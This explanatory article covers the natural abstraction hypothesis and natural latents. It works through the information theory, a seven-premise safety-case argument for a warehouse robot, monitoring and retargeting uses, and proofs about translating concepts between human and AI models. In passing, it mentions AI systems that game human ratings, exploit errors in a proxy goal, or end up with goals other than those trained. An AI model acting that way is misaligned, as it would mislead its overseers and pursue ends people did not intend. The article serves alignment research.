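# Natural abstractions as a basis for guarantees that AI concepts match human concepts

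## What is the natural abstraction hypothesis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has compact high-level summaries, and that a wide range of minds learn roughly the same ones, including those humans use. "Tree", "temperature" and "water bottle" are typical candidates. If the hypothesis is right, a person and a neural network that learn from the same world will both form something close to the concept of a tree, because trees are a real pattern and tracking them helps with prediction. The hypothesis and most of its mathematics come from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), and David Lorell, Wentworth's collaborator.

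The hypothesis interests alignment researchers because people's goals concern high-level things. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth says humans care about things like pants, windows and trees rather than fluctuations in quantum fields. An instruction to keep people safe is of little use if the system has no concept of a person, or has one that differs subtly from ours. A proof of the hypothesis in the right form could therefore support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

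### Same predictions, different concepts

A system can behave as though it understands a concept even if its concept differs from ours, which is why someone might want a proof that the two match. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated this difficulty in 1960 by imagining a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing to another rabbit, and later to an owl, and asking "Gavagai?" each time. The answers all fit. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a second translator who wrote "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" would get the same answers, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an ear attached to one. "Rabbit time-slice" fits equally well, and more pointing will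 not show which translation is right.

Quine concluded from this that there is no fact about which translation is correct, so the translator's problem is not just a lack of evidence. One can reject this conclusion and still see a problem. Quine did not doubt that people communicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, his test of success was smooth conversation, which both translators might achieve. A safety argument needs more than that, because testers only sample some situations, and two concepts that agree in all of those can differ in others.

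Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, restate the problem for models of the world: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while their internal structures differ radically. They credit Quine with popularising the problem, though their version is closer to a related doctrine, the underdetermination of theory by evidence, about which Quine was rather cautious. Respelling a theoretical term throughout a physics textbook, or translating the book into German, strictly produces a different theory with the same predictions. These differences don't matter, because a dictionary turns one version into the other. The troubling case would be two complete theories that make the same predictions but can't be converted into each other by reinterpreting their terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine considered it "an open question" whether such a pair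 could exist.

If an AI's concepts differ from ours but can be translated into them, the problem is manageable, since we can look for the translation. The problem is much worse if no usable translation exists, and the AI's behaviour may not reveal that none does. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a system that encrypts all its inputs, decrypts all its outputs, and has what looks like pure noise in between. Such a system can still behave optimally, so good behaviour alone does not show that an AI shares our concepts.

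Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, which gives them an advantage over Quine's translator, who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on. But researchers lack a principled account of which numbers, or combinations of numbers, amount to a concept.

### What an abstraction is

In Wentworth's usage, an abstraction is a summary of one chunk of the world that keeps the information relevant "far away" and drops the rest. For example, a gear in a gearbox contains a huge number of jiggling atoms, but to predict what it does to the rest of the machine, one needs little more than its angle and how fast it turns.

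The gear's speed can also be measured almost anywhere on the gear. Averaging the velocities of the atoms in a small patch of metal cancels out their thermal motion, and dividing the result by the patch's distance from the axle gives the speed. A patch 2 centimetres from the axle that moves at 10 centimetres per second gives 5 radians per second, and a patch 4 centimetres out moves at 20 centimetres per second and gives the same answer. By contrast, the thermal motion of a single atom can't be recovered from any measurement on the far side of the gear, and it has no predictable effect on the next gear. Researchers in the field call the speed redundant information because many separate parts of the gear carry it.

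Everyday objects can also be summarized with a few numbers. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers specify its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

Wentworth argues that so much detail drops out because physical influence is local. Things act directly only on their neighbours, so information that reaches a distant place has to pass through everything in between, and noise along the way destroys whatever is not preserved almost perfectly. Wentworth calls the mathematical version of this the telephone theorem. Chaos has a similar effect over time. If balls bounce around a sealed box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their starting positions grow until the only useful facts left are the number of balls, the volume of the box and the total energy, which are the quantities the ideal gas law relates to pressure.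 The telephone theorem strictly concerns the limit of ever greater distance, where even the gear's speed is lost. It therefore makes the general picture plausible but doesn't establish which summaries matter at the scale of a gearbox.

### The claims inside the hypothesis

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three subclaims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

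Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims. Testing them requires computing which information about one part of a real or simulated system remains relevant to distant parts, then checking whether the amount of such information is small and whether people have words for it. For convergence, Wentworth hopes for theorems stating which learners will acquire which abstractions in which environments, although experiments would probably have to show which theorems are worth attempting.

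As informal evidence, Wentworth points out in a slide summary that science could hardly work as it does unless small summaries were often enough. The speed of a sled on a hill might in principle depend on billions of variables, but controlling a dozen or so makes it repeatable in practice.

The favourite example of convergence among humans is how babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images. A rule for spotting apples classifies each one as an apple or not, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and finding the right one by elimination alone would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean. This is a strong argument that the list exists, but a weaker one that it comes from the world, since it could also come from the type of brain babies share.

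Later reviewers of Wentworth's programme divided the hypothesis into narrower claims, some about universality (which minds share which abstractions) and others about redundant information (what abstractions are, mathematically). The last column of the table below shows what kind of work could settle each claim.

| Claim | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small stock of abstractions | Empirical |
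| 1b | The stock is roughly discrete | Empirical |
| 1c | Most general-purpose systems are able to learn everything in the stock | Empirical |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both draw on the stock | Empirical |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | A proposed link between an informal idea and a formal one |
| 2b | Resampling, or minimal latents, can define redundant information | Mathematical |
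| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant | Empirical |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons why | Empirical, with support from theorems |

Theorems could also help with 1a to 1c for precisely specified learners and environments, but researchers would still need experiments to test whether actual brains and networks meet the specification.

Claim 1b, that abstractions are roughly discrete, matters because it affects whether we can tell which concept a mind is using. For example, a gear has a speed ω and a temperature T. One mind might track those two quantities, while another might track only a blend such as ω²T, ω³T or any of endless variations. If minds' concepts were spread over that continuum, nobody could be sure of having pointed at one concept rather than a near neighbour. Wentworth compares abstractions to the clusters that algorithms find in data.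 Different algorithms draw slightly different borders, but on a given set of points they tend to find six clusters, or three, or two, and not a smooth range of intermediate answers. Claim 1b similarly allows abstractions to have blurred edges, as long as they don't merge gradually into one another.

Redundancy alone does not guarantee this. Any patch of the gear reveals both ω and T, and therefore ω²T. So even if 2a is true and every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, 1b could still be false.

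Claim 1c allows for differences in experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they learn the concept almost at once when snow falls. The hope is that humans could likewise learn any concepts that an advanced AI has and we lack, at least until those concepts became too detailed for a human brain to hold.

One definition in 2b uses resampling, which means picking one variable at random, erasing its value, drawing a new one consistent with all the others, and repeating this many times. If the motion of one patch of the gear is erased, its speed can be recovered from the other patches, but one atom's jiggle is lost for good. Any information that survives was stored in more than one place. The other definition uses a minimal latent, which is the smallest quantity that accounts for everything the variables have in common.

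The hypothesis does not specify which minds count as "most cognitive systems". When asked about this in the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet address it. This vagueness is a problem because a defender of the hypothesis can always dismiss a mind with alien concepts as an exception.

### Measuring what two minds share

The mathematics of natural abstractions uses three ideas from information theory, all of which can be illustrated with one example. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. Alice sees only the first flip, and Bob sees only the second.

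Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, in bits. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Before any flips, the two coins are equally likely, so the entropy over which coin it is equals 1 bit, the amount of uncertainty that one well-chosen yes-or-no question removes.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty left about X once Y is known. If Alice sees heads, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin is the heads-heavy one; if she sees tails, they are 9 to 1 that it is the other. Either way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. After ten flips, the average would be about 0.003 bits. If it were zero, the flips would determine which coin it is. Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy as their measure of error, so when H(X|Y) is small, they treat X as approximately a function of Y.

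Conditional independence means that the flips give no information about each other once the coin is known. If Alice's flip is heads, the chance that Bob's is heads rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But if Bob already knows that the coin is the heads-heavy one, his chance of heads is 90 per cent whatever Alice saw. The coin's identity therefore explains everything the two observations have in common, and with ten flips each, either observer could work it out almost perfectly alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both of these properties a natural latent. Their physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be estimated from any large chunk of the gas and is all that distant chunks have in common.

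Entropy doesn't measure how much computation it takes to recover information. Suppose someone scrambles a file with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and suppose the function never gives two files the same result. The conditional entropy of the original given the scrambled version is zero, even though nobody could recover the original in practice.

### Four senses of "match"

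Because of that gap between information and effort, "the model has our concept" can mean several things. For example, the model might control a warehouse robot, and the concept might be "there is a person in the aisle".

1. The model holds the same information. Given the robot's internal state, the conditional entropy of "person in the aisle" is close to zero. This is a low bar, and a network that merely copied a clear camera image into memory would pass.
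2. The information translates cheaply. Some translator, meaning a function that takes the model's internal state and returns the value of the human concept, is simple enough for people to find and run. The copied image fails here, because its translator would have to do all the work of recognising people.
3. The concept is a distinct unit inside the model. An identifiable part of the network's activity tracks people and little else, so a researcher can point to it or alter it. A cheap translator does not guarantee this, since it may combine hundreds of parts that all have other jobs.
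4. The model acts on the concept. The robot stops because its internal signal for a person is on. A robot could have a perfectly clean signal for people and still brake only for things that are warm, in which case it would fail to stop for somebody in an insulated suit.

Wentworth's convergence claim is about abstractions that minds "learn and use", so it also covers how minds act on them. A result stated purely in terms of entropy directly addresses only whether the model holds the same information. Wentworth's encrypting system could fully satisfy such a result and still look like noise to an engineer who inspected its internals.

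## What safety argument would a proven hypothesis make possible?

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run warehouse machinery, and a regulator asks for evidence that the system knows when a person is being harmed. Good behaviour in tests would not prove this. If the natural abstraction hypothesis were proven, the company could make another kind of argument, using what people and the system both learn about the world to identify a quantity inside the system that engineers can read or use.

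The argument needs observables, meaning parts of the world that both people and the system make predictions about. Let X1 be the footage from a camera above an aisle and X2 the sound from a microphone beside it. The concept of harm is then a latent variable (or latent), a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the footage and the sound. The two properties of a natural latent are redundancy (either observable alone reveals the latent) and mediation (someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one observable from the other).

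| Premise | In the warehouse | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The human concept is a natural latent over some observables | Footage alone or sound alone reveals whether a person is being harmed, and harm explains what the two have in common | Measurement |
| 2. The model predicts those observables as people do | The model and people give similar odds on what the camera and microphone will record | Measurement |
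| 3. The model's internal state accounts for how the observables depend on each other | To someone who knows the internal state, the footage adds nothing about the sound | Measurement, perhaps with a theorem about what training produces |
| 4. So the concept is a function of that state | The internal state settles whether a person is being harmed | Theorem |
| 5. People can find that function and compute it | Engineers have a translator that runs in time to stop a machine | Both |
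| 6. The model's choices depend on the concept, or a monitor can read it | The machine stops because the harm signal is on, or a separate program stops it | Measurement for a monitor, both for the model's choices |
| 7. All this holds in deployment | It still holds with new staff, new machines and an updated model | Both |

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute similarly breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems, then assesses solutions with both proofs and experiments (Pfau, 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*).

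### What each premise asks for

Only premise 4 has a proof. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if one latent accounts for everything the observables have in common, and each observable alone reveals a second latent, then the first latent determines the second. Harm is something the footage and the sound have in common, so a state that captures everything they have in common must also capture harm. Small errors in premises 1 and 3 cause only small errors in the conclusion, but a small error in premise 2 can cause a larger one.

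The proof uses only half of premise 1. Footage and sound must each reveal harm, but harm need not explain everything they share. It plainly doesn't, since footage of a large dog predicts barking whether or not anyone is hurt. The other half becomes useful when researchers go looking for the concept inside a network. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a die. Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a big, messy neural network. Any 100 rolls reveal the bias fairly well (a face that comes up one time in six shows its frequency to within about 4 percentage points), and the bias explains everything that the first 100 rolls have in common with the next 100. Alice can then draw three conclusions about Bob's network:

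- If some of its activity accounts for all the dependence between the two batches, that activity encodes the bias, possibly along with other things.
- If either batch alone reveals some of its activity, the bias determines that activity. The activity might capture only part of the bias, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up.
- If some of its activity has both properties, that activity and the bias each determine the other, so it is Alice's concept in another notation.

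Everyday concepts are more complicated than the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell expect that concepts such as cars, trees and rolling can be built from natural latents, but each will involve several latents and several sets of conditions. Premise 1 is therefore a simplification even by their account. A particular set of sensors can also miss some kinds of harm. A slow leak of odourless gas could injure people without leaving a trace in the footage or the sound, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about that injury.

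A network that only stores a perfect copy of the footage satisfies premise 3, since someone who knows its internal state has nothing left to learn about the footage. Premise 4 then holds too, but it doesn't imply that a simple translator exists, so the practical value of the argument depends heavily on premise 5. Tests can show that a given translator works on the cases tested, but we would need a theorem to know in advance that a simple one exists.

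Premise 6 is easier to establish for a monitor than for the model's own choices, because a monitor only needs the signal to be present. To show that the model acts on the signal, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. They would also have to rule out that another part of the network can cause the same harmful action without it. Premise 7 extends all of this to untested situations.

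The argument depends on all six unproved premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise had a 95 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have a 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, chance of holding. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. For the argument to fail that rarely, each premise could have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of failing. If the argument failed, the system might still be safe for other reasons, but a developer would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

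The premises also contain idealisations, such as perfect independence between footage and sound. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) accept that every safety argument contains idealisations, but ask developers to show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand and to tie theoretical arguments to evidence. By that standard, a developer would have to measure how far the warehouse departs from the theorem's assumptions and show that the resulting error is small enough that the people in the aisle stay safe.

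### Three uses of the conclusion

The most direct use is monitoring. A program could read the model's own estimate of how likely a plan is to harm someone and block the plan if the estimate is too high. This requires connecting structures inside the network to things outside it that people recognise. Wentworth and Lorell think most of the value of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) for alignment lies in making these connections, rather than in the easier work of reducing a network to a simpler circuit that does the same thing.

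A theorem about shared concepts could help researchers find the internal features that some safety cases rely on. In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for more capable models, one of which involves monitoring a model's internals for features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find these features, since they should almost never be active in normal use and current methods for labelling a feature need examples of it being active. If harm were a natural latent, researchers could identify the matching feature by how it relates to the footage and sound in recordings of past accidents. This would not work as well for an intention to cause harm, because an intention is a fact about the model rather than about a scene that people and the model both observe.

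We could also use a proven hypothesis to state a goal or a rule in the model's own terms. People's goals take their own concepts as inputs, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth gives the example of a person who has planted a tree and wants it to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. To give a machine that goal, we need to connect the "tree" in the person's head to something in the world, and then to something in the machine.

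If the machine already has a concept, specifying it takes much less information. Picking one concept from a list of a million takes about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers, whereas teaching a concept from nothing could take an enormous number of examples. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the general point that the closer a model's concepts are to ours, the less data we need to specify a target. Shared concepts could also help us specify rules. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a proposal for building AI around an explicit model of the world, relies on the hypothesis that keeping all of a certain set of human-understandable features of possible futures near zero makes existential safety highly probable. Such a rule would need features like "a person is being harmed."

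A goal or rule doesn't have to match ours perfectly, but it has to be close everywhere. Let U be how good a plan really is and V the score that the machine gives it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the machine picks plan a, which has the highest score, and the best plan is really b, then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The machine's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best plan. But if V is badly wrong about even a few plans, a powerful search may pick exactly those. Wentworth compares this to a Soviet factory whose managers, judged on the number of nails they produce, make huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. The number of nails was a reasonable measure of success until people began to maximise it. So premise 7 has to meet a higher standard when the concept serves as a goal than when a monitor only reads it occasionally.

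The most ambitious use is "retargeting the search", which Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The proposal assumes that a general search process forms during training, meaning a part of the system that takes in a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. It also assumes that the system develops a concept for something we would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Engineers would find both and rewire the search to aim at that concept. They would probably have to repeat this throughout training to prevent a misaligned system from forming.

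If retargeting worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the possibility that a system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Developers would still have to decide which goal to give the system. Wentworth considers "user intention" more likely than "human values" to have a convenient expression in the system's own terms. He does not think the basic method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. *Convergence of abstractions*, which sets out a separate research agenda, similarly describes pointing an optimiser at a model's representation of human values as "far from a sufficient plan", though possibly a key stage in one.

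Some commenters doubted that a search can change its goal so easily. Chess engines are fast because they have learned shortcuts for winning. If the engine Stockfish had to keep as many pawns as possible instead, its method of judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points, ignoring walls, is a helpful guide to the route between them. People also switch goals all the time. Wentworth describes a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas.

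The maze example shows that reusable shortcuts exist, but not that training will favour them. Training on a wide range of tasks should favour them more than training a chess engine does, so retargeting seems most plausible for general systems, though it might make even those less capable. The concept may also be too vague to use as a goal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that training gives a model concepts only as precise as its training objective requires. A model's concept of harm could be precise enough to predict accident reports but not precise enough to serve as a goal.

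### Comparison with published safety cases

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments into four groups, in a framework that influenced much of the later work on AI safety cases. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. An argument from shared concepts could support the use of a monitor as a control measure, or a claim that the system is trustworthy.

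The argument closest to it in the framework is "eliciting latent knowledge", a form of trustworthiness argument that Clymer and colleagues take from Paul Christiano. Developers find out what a system believes, then show that it believes its actions won't lead to bad outcomes and that it is well enough informed for its beliefs to be trusted. A theorem about shared concepts would help with the first task, because a system's belief that an action is harmless is reassuring only if its concept of harm matches ours. Clymer and colleagues thought this argument could work for arbitrarily capable systems, but noted in 2024 that nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs.

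They also considered formal proofs of safety, which they rated as strong in principle but weak in practicality. They knew of no formal property that would establish trustworthiness, and they expected the weakest part of such a proof to be its assumptions, which might not hold in the real world. The seven-premise argument has the same weakness, because its proof covers only one premise and measurements must support most of the others.

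Theory has nevertheless started to play a larger part in safety cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) was the first sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer so that a human judge can give more accurate feedback. The theory is therefore about how to reward good answers and does not require the system's concepts to match ours.

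Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader criticism from the field of safety assurance, which covers industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that AI safety cases concentrate too much on whether a finished system passes its tests. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. A proper safety case would identify hazards at the start, reduce them at each stage, record the risk that remains, and continue until the system is retired. The argument from shared concepts gives a reason to expect good behaviour, which a list of passed tests does not. But to satisfy Feakins and colleagues, developers would also have to show how their choice of training data and sensors made a shared concept of harm more likely, and someone would have to take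 responsibility for injuries the sensors might miss.

Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can cope with the complexity of large neural networks. This matters less for premise 4, because the theorem concerns probabilities and applies to a network of any size. But complexity does make it harder to check premise 3 on an actual network and to find the translator that premise 5 requires.

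None of these published arguments depends on a proof that AI systems share our concepts, mainly because nobody could yet support the other premises such an argument would need. Developers have to make decisions in the meantime, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues from experience with earlier models, training incentives and an assessment of the current model's behaviour. An argument from shared concepts would also address only part of what worries developers, since a system could share our concept of harm exactly and cause harm anyway. The field is small too, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research.

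### Wentworth and Lorell's route

Wentworth does not propose applying the seven-premise argument to today's models. When a reader asked about the path to safety applications, Wentworth replied that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. Wentworth plans to work out the core of a theory of agency first, then turn it into something engineers can use.

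Theory comes first because researchers currently have to guess which parts of a network stand for concepts. They might choose single neurons, or directions in the space of a network's activity, and then find that each one responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because people impose their own units on a system instead of discovering the units it uses, though many take it to mean that networks are hopelessly complicated.

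Wentworth hopes eventually to prove a "grand theorem" that would identify those units. One line of work is about which structures in the world make good concepts for any mind, as energy does for a gas. The other is about how training builds such structures into a network. The theorem would connect the two lines of work by showing that certain structures in brains and in trained networks tend to match the same structures in the world. Researchers would then know where to look in a network and what they had found, which would supply much of what premises 3 and 5 lack.

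Most of this work remains to be done. Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* describes natural latents as a first "foothold" on the question about the world. They help show which information a concept has to carry, but are much less help in showing how a mind should represent it or what laws connect one concept to another. The question about training is even more open.

Even if the hypothesis were proven, aligning an AI system would take further work. Wentworth expects the hypothesis to be broadly true, but in a 2020 post gave only about a 10 per cent chance that developers could rely on it and align a system simply by rewarding good behaviour. Human raters make systematic errors, so a system may learn to aim for whatever earns high ratings even if it also has the concept the raters had in mind. It would be much worse if the hypothesis were false. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*,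 Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems will have fundamentally alien concepts, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects. In that case, Wentworth thinks, a powerful system could not reliably follow instructions, because nothing in its model of the world would correspond to what the instructions mean.

Others doubt that there is time to develop a theory. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that theory will probably not become good enough in the short term to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed, but that existing techniques may be adequate for early systems as powerful as humans. The post acknowledges that this largely means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. Wentworth responds to short timelines by proposing to hand some of the theoretical work to AI systems. People's understanding would then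 limit progress, because they would still have to tell real advances from plausible-looking nonsense.

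## What has been proved about translating concepts between two minds?

Wentworth and Lorell proved in 2025 that if a person's concept is a natural latent over two observables that an AI also predicts, then whatever the AI uses to explain those observables determines the person's concept, to within an error we can calculate. They also proved a converse: if we know nothing else about the AI, no weaker condition on the concept guarantees a translation. A related conjecture, about concepts that the observables only partly reveal, was not proved until August 2026.

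### Alice, Bob and two observables

The theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Here, Alice is the human and Bob is the AI. Both models assign probabilities to the observables X1 and X2, such as the footage and the sound in the warehouse, and each has its own latents. R stands for Alice's latent and M for Bob's, because the main theorem requires R to be redundant and M to mediate.

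Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observables:

P(x1, x2 | Alice's model) = P(x1, x2 | Bob's model) for all x1 and x2.

The two minds can disagree about the rest of the world, but they have to split what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way.

Bob's latent must account for the whole relationship between the observables. For every value m of M,

P(x1, x2 | m) = P(x1 | m) × P(x2 | m).

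This is the mediation condition. When it holds only approximately, the error is I(X1; X2|M), the mutual information that remains between X1 and X2 once M is known. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Alice's latent must be recoverable from either observable alone. There must be functions f1 and f2 such that

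R = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

This is the redundancy condition, and its error is the larger of H(R|X1) and H(R|X2). R and M belong to different models, but it still makes sense to ask how well M predicts R, because R is nearly a function of what both agents observe.

### A mediator determines anything redundant

If the mediation error of M is at most ε_med and the redundancy error of R is at most ε_red, then

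H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

When both errors are zero, M completely determines R, because M accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2, and R can be recovered from either one alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the bound with diagrams, but for two observables it also follows from a little algebra. Split Alice's remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H(R|M) = H(R|M, X1) + I(R; X1|M).

The first part is what remains unknown about R after seeing both M and X1. It can't exceed H(R|X1), which is at most ε_red. The second part is what X1 adds about R for someone who already knows M. This can't exceed what X1 adds about R and X2 together, so

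I(R; X1|M) ≤ I(X1; X2|M) + I(X1; R|M, X2) ≤ ε_med + H(R|X2) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

The theorem requires little of Bob's latent M, which can contain any amount of irrelevant information as long as it includes everything the two observables share. For example, suppose X1 and X2 are distant chunks of a gas, and Alice's latent R is whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C. M could be the pressure and temperature, those two plus the result of an unrelated die roll, or even the position and velocity of every particle in one chunk. Each of these determines R. The condition on Alice's latent is stricter, since it can contain only what both observables fully reveal. It therefore helps to treat the human as Alice, because we can choose and test our own concept and don't need Bob's latent to be natural too.

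An error in bits can be turned into an error rate. Someone who knows M and always guesses the most likely value of R will be wrong with probability at most H(R|M)/2, so an error of 0.12 bits means at most 6 per cent of guesses are wrong. This bound may be useless for a rare event. If a person is harmed in 1 out of 1,000 recordings, the entropy of "harm" is only about 0.011 bits, and a translator that always answered "no harm" would satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. To guarantee anything about harm this rare, the error has to be much smaller than 0.011 bits.

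### When a translation is guaranteed

The second theorem assumes that the agents agree on the observables and that both latents mediate. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent R is a function of Bob's latent M, whatever M is, if and only if R is also redundant, which makes R a natural latent.

The "if" half is the theorem above. For the "only if" half, Bob could take the first observable as his latent, M = X1. This always mediates, because someone who knows X1 has nothing left to learn about it from X2. So if R is a function of every possible M, it must be a function of X1. Bob could equally have chosen X2, so R must also be a function of X2, which makes it redundant.

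The argument also works approximately. If Alice wants H(R|M) to be at most ε for every exact mediator M, the redundancy error must be at most ε. A redundancy error of ε guarantees that H(R|M) is at most 2ε for every such mediator.

An AI that stores raw footage is therefore the hard case for any concept that the footage doesn't determine. The "only if" half shows that Alice can't rule out that Bob lacks such concepts when he is free to use any mediator, but it doesn't show that actual AI systems will lack them. If we knew, for example, that Bob had too little memory to store the raw footage, a weaker condition on R might be enough.

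Requiring Alice's latent to mediate gives the concept some content. A latent that always takes the value "yes" is perfectly redundant and translates into every ontology, but it explains nothing. If R is redundant and also mediates, then R determines every other redundant latent, and every other mediator determines R. So if Bob's latent M is also natural, R and M determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same guarantee to ensure that their concepts carry over to future theories. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains everything that connects them, then a natural latent from the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. The old theorist doesn't need to know what the new theory will be. For AI safety, this means the result doesn't depend on a particular architecture and would cover systems nobody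 has invented yet.

This result concerns translation, but the natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that minds converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect convergence. A system that has to pass the information for its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent the smallest mediator, and a system that has to cope with losing individual inputs should tend to track whatever is redundant among them. Natural latents are both the smallest mediators and redundant, but neither theorem shows that training will produce them.

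### A shared bit

Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let the observables be X1 = (c, a) and X2 = (c, b). Each observable reveals c, and once c is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. So c is an exact natural latent, and it accounts for the whole 1 bit of information that X1 and X2 share.

Bob need not have any single component that tracks c. For example, M could consist of a and a second bit that is 1 when a and c differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about c, but together they determine it. If M were instead (a, b), it would give no information about c. The theorem allows this because that M has a mediation error of 1 bit (X1 still reveals the c in X2), so the bound on H(c|M) is exactly 1 bit.

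If this example is laid out as a table, with the four values of X1 down the side and the four values of X2 across the top, the possible combinations form two separate blocks, one for c = 0 and one for c = 1. Within each block, the row gives no information about the column. Two observables have an exact natural latent only if their table divides into blocks in this way, and the latent is the label of the block.

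### A noisy copy

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The two share 0.53 bits of information, but they have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of values can occur, so the table has only one block. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from either bit alone, and a constant does not explain why the bits usually match.

An approximate latent doesn't work well either. If Alice uses a constant, the redundancy error is zero, but the mediation error is the full 0.53 bits. If she uses X1, it mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X2 has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X1. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* points out that a constant and a copy of one observable are available as fallbacks for any pair. For this pair, no function of the two bits has a smaller total error than a copy.

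With less noise, the copy becomes a good natural latent. Its error falls to 0.08 bits when 1 per cent of copies are wrong and to 0.011 bits when 0.1 per cent are. How closely two observables must agree therefore depends on how much uncertainty Alice can tolerate in the translation. The amount of information they share is a poor guide, because they can share half a bit through a correlation that no common variable captures.

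### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often). She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips, M is the coin's true bias, and R is the median of the first batch.

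The bias mediates exactly, because the batches are independent once the bias is known. The median is only approximately redundant, because Carol can read it off the first batch but has to guess it from the second, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in much doubt only for coins with a bias between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, which make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities.

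The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. We can halve this bound by counting the two redundancy errors separately, since the error for the first batch is zero. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the general bound is roughly three times too large here.

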